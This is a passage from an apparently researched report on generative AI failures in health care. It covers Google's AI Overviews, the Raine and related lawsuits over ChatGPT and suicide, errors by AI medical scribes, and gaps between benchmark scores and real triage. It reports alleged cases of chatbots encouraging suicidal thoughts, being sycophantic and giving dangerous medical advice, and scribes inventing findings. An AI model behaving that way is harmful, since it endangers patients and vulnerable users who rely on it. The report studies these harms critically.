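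That defence is weakest for the liver tests, because laboratories use different ranges. A summary can copy one laboratory's figures correctly and still mislead a patient whose blood was tested at another. Google's clinicians and the charities could therefore both be reasonable in calling the same figures accurate and dangerous, respectively.

By 11 January, Google had removed the summaries for two searches about the normal range of liver tests. The Guardian found that slightly rewording the searches still produced a summary.

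The investigation used searches and expert opinion to show errors in a live product. It identified no patient who had come to harm, so under the OECD's definition it describes hazards. Only Google could estimate how many people saw each summary, and even Google would not know how many changed their diet or cancelled an appointment because of it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The chatbot conversations in the lawsuits over suicides survive, unlike those in the bromide case, but the two sides disagree about whether those conversations caused the deaths.

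Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The previous autumn, another family had brought a similar case against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters.

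Adam's parents say that he first used ChatGPT for homework, and that over several months it encouraged his suicidal thoughts and isolated him from people who loved him. They make seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI*, including wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. Two rest on strict product liability, so the parents would have to prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless.

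According to Fortune (2025), Adam's parents also allege that OpenAI's systems recognised how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* describes a tenfold increase in self-harm flags on Adam's account and states that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. The organisation advised the parents' lawyers, so it is not a neutral source. The sixfold figure also means little without the transcripts, because a message urging someone to call a suicide helpline mentions suicide too.

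OpenAI filed its defence in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but argued that the full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It added that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it.

In the same filing, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and cited terms that forbid teenagers to use it without a parent's consent, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025). OpenAI also relied on Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. That argument is harder to make for a chatbot than for a social network, because the company's own model writes the replies.

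Both sides' accounts of the conversations could be accurate. Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 99 per cent of messages that suggest suicidal thoughts. Someone who sends ten such messages has about a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe reply, and someone who sends 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. The person who sends 300 could expect 297 safe replies, many of them urging him to get help, and three unsafe ones. Counting the safe replies would not show whether the unsafe ones did harm.

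The calculation assumes that the chatbot stays equally reliable throughout, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it may not. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the lawsuit, said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline the first time someone mentioned suicide, then many messages later give a reply that went against its safeguards. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block a reply.

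This is strong evidence of a general weakness, since it comes from the company that has the logs and a financial reason to deny the problem. It does not show that the weakness affected Adam's conversations. OpenAI says his parents quoted only selected parts of them, and The Decoder reports that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The public can't check either side's account until a court unseals them.

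The claims concern versions of GPT-4o that preceded the overly flattering update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Adam died about two weeks before that update was released.

### What OpenAI changed

In August 2025, OpenAI's staff reviewed conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, and they could call the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. A person in distress may stop confiding in a chatbot that reports them, and ending the conversation could cut off the only source still suggesting a helpline. But a company can still offer other help, such as contacting someone the user has chosen.

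In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced that it would introduce parental controls and send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It released the controls in September 2025. Parents can receive safety notifications about a teenager's use of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In 2026 the company also added Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name someone for ChatGPT to notify if there are signs that the user may need support.

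OpenAI has also tried to improve the replies themselves. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour.

A more recent change addresses risks that become clear only over time. The system writes short safety summaries of worrying signs from earlier exchanges so the model can use them later. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes about the user.

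These measures fit the weaknesses that OpenAI admitted, and the improvements are large. But the company chose the standard and ran the tests, and the figures measure only the chatbot's replies, so they can't show whether fewer users have harmed themselves.

### Where the lawsuits stand

On 6 November 2025, seven more lawsuits were filed against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide. Fortune reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

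San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, then combined 12 California cases, including Raine, for pretrial work. OpenAI supported coordination and Adam's parents opposed it. Coordination lets the families share evidence and avoids conflicting rulings, but it can slow down the first case filed. The order paused all 12 cases until the court system assigned a judge to run them.

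That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December 2026, the number of suits in the group had grown to 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would mean strict product liability does not apply and the families would have to prove negligence.

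None of these cases seems to have reached a verdict, so no court has found that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. The earlier litigation against Character.AI won't produce such a finding about its chatbot either, because the company has settled, as Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. The judge in the first of those cases had let most of the family's claims proceed. A federal judge has also allowed a case over a murder-suicide to continue alongside a related state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. That ruling was about which court should hear the claims, not whether they are true.

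Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states' examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide and delusions. A state might win by proving that OpenAI misled consumers, which would punish the company without settling for the families whether ChatGPT caused a particular death.

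### Medical advice cases in 2026

Two of the new lawsuits are closer to the methotrexate example, because they concern ordinary medical advice. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures. She died in 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents accuse OpenAI of effectively practising medicine without a licence.

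In the other case, a Florida pastor says ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries.

The evidence needed to test these claims probably exists. In the epilepsy case, a court could compare the chat with the woman's prescriptions and the amount of medicine she had left. If ChatGPT wrote the schedule and she followed it, the court would still have to decide whether the lower dose caused her death, since people with epilepsy sometimes die even when they take their medicine as prescribed. In the pastor's case, doctors would have to judge whether earlier treatment would have prevented the embolism, and the court would have to decide whether he would otherwise have sought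 it.

Both cases are still allegations. No confirmed case from 2026 with evidence as strong as the bromide report's seems to have been published. Psychiatrists have also begun to describe patients who became psychotic while using chatbots. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) report one such case, but say it remains unclear how often a chatbot causes a new illness and how often it worsens an existing one.

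### Who found the failures, and who had to report them

In every case, someone outside the company made the failure public. The table also includes the Habib case, one of the 33 coordinated suits, because it concerns a more recent death. In that suit, a father in Lebanon alleges that conversations with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide in April 2026.

| Case | Who made it public | What is established | Did an AI law require the company to report it? |
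|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide | The patient's doctors | The poisoning, but not ChatGPT's exact words | No, it happened before these laws applied |
| Tessa | A user | Harmful advice, with no known injury | No, it happened before these laws applied |
| AI Overviews | Journalists and health charities | Misleading answers, with no identified injury | Probably not, without a known serious harm |
| Raine | His parents | The death, but not its cause | No, it happened before these laws applied |
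| Habib | His father | The death, but not its cause | Possibly, under EU law |

The Habib case is the only one where a duty is a serious possibility, because Article 55 of the EU AI Act was in force by April 2026. But the boy died outside the EU, and the Article does not specify whether it covers deaths there.

Even with a clear duty to report, the report might have come late. The boy's family told The San Francisco Focal that Lebanese investigators examined his devices and left the family without information for three months. The family sued in October, almost six months after he died, and OpenAI may not have known of the death until it heard from their lawyers.

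The doctors in Seattle learned that their patient had used ChatGPT only because he recovered enough to tell them. If he hadn't told them, his record would have shown only that he poisoned himself with a chemical he bought online. Eichenberger and colleagues advise doctors to consider AI when they ask patients where they get their health information. One extra question could uncover cases that no AI provider can see.

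## What has gone wrong with the AI tools that clinicians use?

Doctors use generative AI in their own work too, mostly for writing. AI scribes draft visit notes, and similar tools draft replies to patients or summarise hospital stays. A clinician is supposed to check each draft, so most known failures are errors that a doctor caught or that researchers found in tests. It is much harder to find out how many errors doctors miss.

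### From speech to a signed note

A scribe picks up the conversation through microphones and separates the voices to tell who said what. A speech-recognition model then turns the sound into a transcript, and a large language model turns the transcript into a note with headings such as history, examination and plan. The doctor corrects and signs the note. According to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, scribes can also draft referral and discharge letters, and some enter information directly into the patient's electronic record.

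Errors can enter at any of these stages. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) reports interviews with doctors about their AI scribes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026), doctors in a Californian health system rated their own AI-drafted notes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) compares notes with transcripts.

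| Type of error | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | A patient from Iran became a patient from Iraq | Glauser |
| Wrong person | A spouse's anxiety medicine appeared as the patient's | Taylor and colleagues |
| Summarising | A heart tracing that the clinic still had to arrange appeared as already done | Fox and colleagues |
| Invention | Notes of telephone consultations included a physical examination | Fox and colleagues |

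A later stage can also turn a small gap left by an earlier one into a serious error. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take 10 mg of methotrexate once a week, but a cough drowns out "once a week". The transcript would contain the dose but not the frequency, and the language model might add "once daily", as for most tablets. The note would then look complete, and nobody could tell from it which stage had failed.

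Fox and colleagues found real cases in which AI-generated notes replaced inaudible speech with invented details. In one recording the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

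### Whisper and Pieces in 2024

Concern about invented text in medical transcripts grew in 2024, largely because of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran thousands of short recordings through the model. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38 per cent of these were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence. The recordings weren't medical consultations, and the study tested versions from 2023, so the 1 per cent figure is not an error rate for today's AI scribes.

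In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using Nabla's AI scribe, which was based on OpenAI's Whisper model, although OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Nabla deleted the original audio to protect patients' privacy, so a doctor who suspected that the scribe had invented a sentence had no recording to check.

A month earlier, the Texas attorney general had announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figures it advertises in future.

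The advertised rate would have been very hard to prove. Someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95 per cent confident that they affect fewer than 1 summary in 100,000. The settlement concerned advertising, and the attorney general did not identify an injured patient.

### What doctors found at UC Davis

Taylor and colleagues describe a pilot at UC Davis Health in July and August 2024. Thirty-one doctors volunteered to use an AI scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes, and the doctors rated 356 of them. For each error, they scored the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

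| Error | Notes affected | Share of 356 | Notes where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 18.0% | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 | 11.5% | 9 |
| Real information included by mistake or misattributed | 33 | 9.3% | 5 |
| Bias | 4 | 1.1% | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be potentially serious. Nineteen notes (5.3 per cent) had at least one error that scored 4 or 5. One of these included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another included an incorrect instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

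The doctors caught these errors while using the scribe, and their scores describe what could have happened. The real error rate may be higher, because the doctors judged their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later. If a doctor forgot a symptom that the scribe also left out, the survey would not have recorded the omission. The doctors were also early adopters who volunteered, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. Another doctor might have scored the same errors differently.

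### Comparing notes with what people said

Researchers who know exactly what people said during a visit can find errors that doctors forget. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real appointments into scripts. Researchers at MedStar Health, a US hospital group, read the patients' lines and medical residents read the doctors', while two commercial AI scribes produced notes. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes (70 per cent). Omissions made up 83 per cent of one product's errors and 54 per cent of the other's.

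Fox and colleagues ran a larger test on three unnamed commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. The scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations, which included British ones with real doctors and actors as patients, American ones from a research collection, and 40 that the researchers wrote. One AI model searched the notes for errors. Two models then tried to refute each important finding, and a third settled disagreements. This method found at least one error in 177 notes (31.3 per cent).

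Some errors were dangerous and easy to overlook. One note listed half the paracetamol dose that the doctor had prescribed. Another listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen that the patient took for period pain. In one consultation the doctor suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed to a wrist brace, but two of the products recorded the splint as fitted.

The scribes had no access to a patient record, so the test was harder in one respect than normal use. A hospital's system would often supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. If invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8 per cent.

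The result also depends heavily on how strict the checking is. Fox and colleagues repeated the check on a fifth of the notes, using the same AI model with different instructions. The model confirmed 9.3 per cent of the suspected errors when strictly instructed to reject any finding it could reasonably dispute, and 79.0 per cent under a lenient instruction. The share of these notes with a confirmed error ranged from 28 to 97 per cent, depending on the standard.

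Doctors who checked samples of the findings didn't settle which standard was right. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also accepted all 13 suspected errors in their samples that the AI models had rejected. The strict standard may therefore miss many real errors, or doctors may tend to accept any suspected error they are shown.

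The figures of 5.3 per cent at UC Davis, 31.3 per cent here and 70 per cent at MedStar therefore don't show that one scribe is worse than another. A hospital comparing products should test them on the same consultations and apply the same rules to each.

### Ontario's procurement tests

The Canadian province of Ontario did give every bidder the same test, but paid little attention to the results. Supply Ontario, its purchasing agency, wanted a list of approved scribes that doctors and other health workers could buy. It sent each company two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published on 12 May, examined their comments on the 20 companies that won approval:

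- 9 scribes invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found"
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and 6 did so in both

Every approved scribe made at least one of these kinds of error. The accuracy of the notes counted for 20 of the 530 available points, or about 4 per cent, while a company's presence in Ontario counted for 159. A company needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so one that scored zero for accuracy could still have won approval with as many as 510 points.

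The test may even have made the products look better than they are. Companies generated the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor general pointed out that a company could have processed the recording several times, and that its signed statement was the only safeguard against it altering the result.

Stephen Crawford, the Ontario minister responsible for procurement, replied that the AI scribes' errors occurred in testing, not in real-world use, and that doctors make the final decisions about treatment. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026) also reports his estimate that scribes save doctors around five hours of clerical work a week. The Ontario broadcaster CHCH quotes him as saying the software is "not actually in operational use with doctors". The auditor general, Shelley Spence,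 answered that her own doctor had recently used a scribe during her appointment.

Crawford was right about the errors, since the audit found them in tests and identified no injured patient. But doctors had been able to buy the approved products since April 2025. Nothing in the audit indicates that the companies had to fix the errors before approval, so the test results were a reason to check for the same errors in practice.

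Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped to develop a scribe, raised a better objection when he told Glauser that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had improved a great deal since. The audit therefore can't show how accurate the same products are now. But the notes that Fox and colleagues tested in 2026 still contained wrong drugs and invented findings, so newer models have not eliminated the problem.

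Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores for future AI purchases but refused to give accuracy more weight. It also agreed to look into whether scribes could require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed each note.

### Replies to patients

Hospitals also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages in online portals. Errors in these replies can be more dangerous than errors in notes, because the patient may act on a reply at once. A pharmacist might question a prescription for daily methotrexate but would not see a message telling the patient to take it daily.

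The drafts have often done well in tests. In one comparison, health professionals preferred a chatbot's answers to doctors' in 78.6 per cent of evaluations. But *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that the questions came from a public forum, that the chatbot wrote much longer answers, and that nobody measured what happened to patients.

In live use, the drafts needed more work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the real-world pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them before sending. Time savings were inconsistent. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which reviewing the draft may cancel out. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors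 Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives a similar warning, based on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors.

### How much can a doctor's review catch?

Defenders and critics of AI scribes mostly agree that a doctor must check every note. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors considered their scribe safe as long as a doctor checked every note. Li compares a scribe to dictation software, whose output doctors have always had to check. The comparison works for misheard words but less well for other errors, because dictation software doesn't select what to leave out.

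Omissions are the hardest errors for a doctor to catch when reviewing a note, because the doctor has to remember the conversation to notice them. Biro and colleagues point out that this is harder if the doctor reviews the notes after seeing several more patients. An invented detail can also be hard to catch if it is plausible. A doctor who examines most patients could easily overlook an invented normal examination in the note of a telephone call.

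The editing data from UC Davis give some reason for concern, but they are ambiguous. Of the 960 notes with such data, doctors left 143 (14.9 per cent) unedited. A careful doctor could sign a correct note unchanged, and the doctors found nothing wrong with 68 per cent of the notes they rated. An edited note may still contain an error, such as a wrong dose that the doctor missed while changing the style. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 per cent for one doctor to 69.3 per cent for another, which suggests that they had very different ideas of what reviewing a note involved. To measure how well review works, researchers would have to compare the recording, the draft and the signed note.

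Checking notes thoroughly also takes time, and saving time is the main reason for buying an AI scribe. Glauser cites a study of five US academic medical centres in which scribes reduced documentation by 16 minutes for every eight hours of patient care. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time, the saving is 48 seconds per patient, so spending an extra minute checking each note would more than cancel it.

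The auditor general recommended a compulsory box for doctors to tick to confirm that they have read the note. This would at least remind them to read it and record their claim to have done so, but a hurried doctor could still tick the box without reading the note.

Some doctors try to prevent errors during the visit instead. Li repeats important details aloud, and others spell out drug names or give both the brand name and the generic name. These habits take little effort and let the patient correct a misunderstanding, though they can't stop the language model from omitting a detail it received correctly. Scribes could also leave a visible gap in the note when an answer is inaudible. In the case of the aspirin allergy, "allergies: inaudible" would have prompted the doctor to ask again.

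Software can also help to check notes. Fox and colleagues cite research in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2 per cent of the statements in hospital summaries. A checker that only verifies statements can't find omissions, so it would also need to check whether each important fact in the transcript appears in the note.

*AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how errors in a signed note can spread when later notes, referrals and other AI tools reuse the note. If an AI scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that the patient mentioned it. A wrong dose can pass from the note into the medication list, where it looks like an established fact. Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow errors through the record and find out whether anyone corrects them before they affect care.

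### Notes written without AI, and the benefits of scribes

Doctors also make mistakes when they write notes themselves, so the errors of AI scribes need to be compared with theirs. Fox and colleagues summarise two such comparisons. In one, by a company that makes a scribe, reviewers reported hallucinations in 31 per cent of the AI notes and 20 per cent of the doctors' own notes for the same visits. The company had an interest in the result, and the reviewers probably defined hallucinations broadly, since they found them in a fifth of human notes. In the other, 30 raters who didn't know who had written each note compared notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 humans on five standard cases. The human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality.

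Human notes did better in both comparisons. But the note-takers in the second study worked on a few set cases, and a tired doctor writing up the day's last visits at home may do worse. Neither result shows whether either kind of note is better for patients.

The benefits to doctors are better documented, though smaller than early reports suggested. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which 238 doctors used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla's scribe or neither for two months. Nabla's users spent 9.5 per cent less time on each note than the control group. The difference for DAX users was 1.7 per cent, which could easily have been due to chance. Doctors who used either scribe reported somewhat less stress and exhaustion.

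*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports a larger effect, with the share of clinicians reporting burnout falling from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days with a scribe. The study compared the same people before and after, without a control group, so other changes may explain part of the fall. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a review of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation work, but also found that the studies' methods were generally poor.

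Exhausted doctors report more medical errors, so reducing burnout could make patients safer. That is a reasonable argument for using scribes despite their faults, but few studies have tested it. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* found only six eligible studies of scribes in real use, and those studies rarely examined transcription errors, invented content or the quality of care.

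### Have these errors injured patients?

The UCLA trial recorded one mild patient safety event in about 15,000 visits where doctors used an AI scribe. Doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, these were mostly omissions and wrong pronouns. The low count of safety events is somewhat reassuring, but the trial lasted only two months and relied on doctors to notice errors in their own notes.

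Neither the UC Davis pilot nor the Ontario audit traced an injury to a scribe. *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes reports by clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, that software from the company Abridge often produced inaccurate notes. The entry lists physical injury as the type of harm, but it describes only the time clinicians spent correcting notes and the risk to patients from missed errors.

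A real injury could be as hard to trace as the methotrexate overdose. If an AI scribe left out a patient's penicillin allergy and another doctor prescribed the drug a year later, investigators could identify the scribe's error only if someone had kept the recording or transcript, or the patient remembered mentioning the allergy.

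## Why did testing not predict the harm?

Testing sometimes did predict the harm. Ontario's assessors saw AI scribes invent findings and record the wrong drugs, and the province approved the products anyway. More often, the tests measured something other than what later went wrong. Tessa's trial covered replies that people had written. Large language models now score very well on medical exams, but those exams don't involve a patient who has to act on the answer. Researchers have since examined several reasons for this gap. Nearly all their evidence also comes from tests, so it can explain how a model might harm patients but seldom shows that one did.

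### Patients don't ask questions the way testers do

Testers usually give the model a complete description of the case, whereas patients type whatever seems relevant and then have to decide what to do with the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three models or, in the control group, anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants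 answered up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 340 | 343 | 314 | 301 |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Model alone chose the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

Participants using the models did much worse than the models had done alone. With each model, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of responses and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the best action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

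Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only 69 per cent of conversations with participants. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and 16 began with incomplete information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The larger loss came when participants chose from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

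The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent while the people using it scored below 20 per cent. They then replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the best action 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 43 per cent for real people. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would get wrong, and did not predict this at all for naming conditions.

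Participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and someone in real pain might try harder or think less clearly. Nobody was hurt, so the study shows bad decisions rather than harm. It still suggests how a case like the bromide poisoning could happen, if the man never mentioned that he planned to eat the substitute.

### Exams reward the right answer and ignore what is missing

An exam question might describe a woman with arthritis and ask which drug she needs. A model that picks methotrexate gets full marks, even if it would not have told her to take it weekly or have regular blood tests.

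Exams also make the task easier for the model by including the relevant facts. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a study of 21 models on 29 standard cases. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time, but they did poorly at differential diagnosis, listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A doctor needs that list early on, when overlooking a condition can mean that nobody orders the right test.

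The most detailed evidence on omissions comes from *First, do NOHARM* by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, updated 2026). They took 100 real questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists and rewrote them so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower as an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

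The main results cover 20 general models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases. Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, so a hospital's choice of product could make a large difference.

Wu and colleagues point out that these percentages are not rates of injury. The software that marked the answers often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The figures are most relevant to people who treat the model's answer as complete, which patients are more likely to do than specialists.

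The researchers also calculated that a doctor doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, which was worse than any of the models. A patient who can't see a specialist for months may therefore be safer with an incomplete answer than with none.

In a related trial, 101 US doctors worked through some of the cases with and without AI. They wrote better plans with it, but often left out good suggestions from the model. The trial used GPT-5.4, which is much newer than the models in the Oxford-led study. Information can therefore be lost between the model and its user even when the model is newer and the user is a doctor.

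### Triage is least reliable where it matters most

An average score can hide failures in the cases that matter most. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how soon they need care, and 20 of them have an emergency. If it advises 95 per cent of the others correctly but only half of those with an emergency, it still scores 94 per cent overall, even though it tells ten people in danger to wait.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai researchers published the first independent safety evaluation on 23 February, according to the New York institution's release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the chatbot on 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine. They presented each case in 16 versions, which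 gave 960 responses, and compared the advice with the level of urgency three physicians had assigned.

The tool did well with the two middle levels of urgency. But it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of emergencies and too urgent in 65 per cent of non-urgent cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the AAFP, a US association of family doctors. *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, gives the error rates as 35 per cent for non-urgent cases and 48 per cent for emergencies, but those are probably the shares that the tool got right.

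ChatGPT Health recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions. It did worse when "the danger is not immediately obvious", as Ramaswamy told Digital Health (*ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*). It advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

When the case description played down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high. If the chance of such advice were normally 10 per cent, that would raise it to about 57 per cent. Real patients may well play down their symptoms, since participants in Bean and colleagues' study tended to underestimate how urgent their scenarios were. A test in which every patient describes their symptoms frankly would miss this effect.

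The tool also displayed crisis messages inconsistently in cases of suicidal thoughts. A test with short prompts could underestimate that problem, because OpenAI's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, as the company has acknowledged.

Clinicians wrote these cases, whereas real users can add details or ask follow-up questions. That might improve the advice, though in the Oxford-led study real conversations made the results worse. The test also did not identify any patient who had delayed care, and someone struggling to breathe might call an ambulance whatever a chatbot recommends. The 52 per cent figure therefore shows a serious weakness in a product that people were already using, but it does not measure how many of them came to harm.

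### Rare failures escape small tests

A system that passes every test can still fail many times in use. If it fails with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence. That rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

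| Trials without a failure | The true rate could still be | Failures in a million consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | up to 20,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | up to 2,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | up to 200 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | up to 10 |

Small tests are good at finding common failures but can miss rare ones. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which four older models gave unsafe answers to between 5 and 13 per cent of 222 patient questions. A model that answered all 222 safely could still fail on more than one in every hundred questions, or it could never fail, and the result would not show which.

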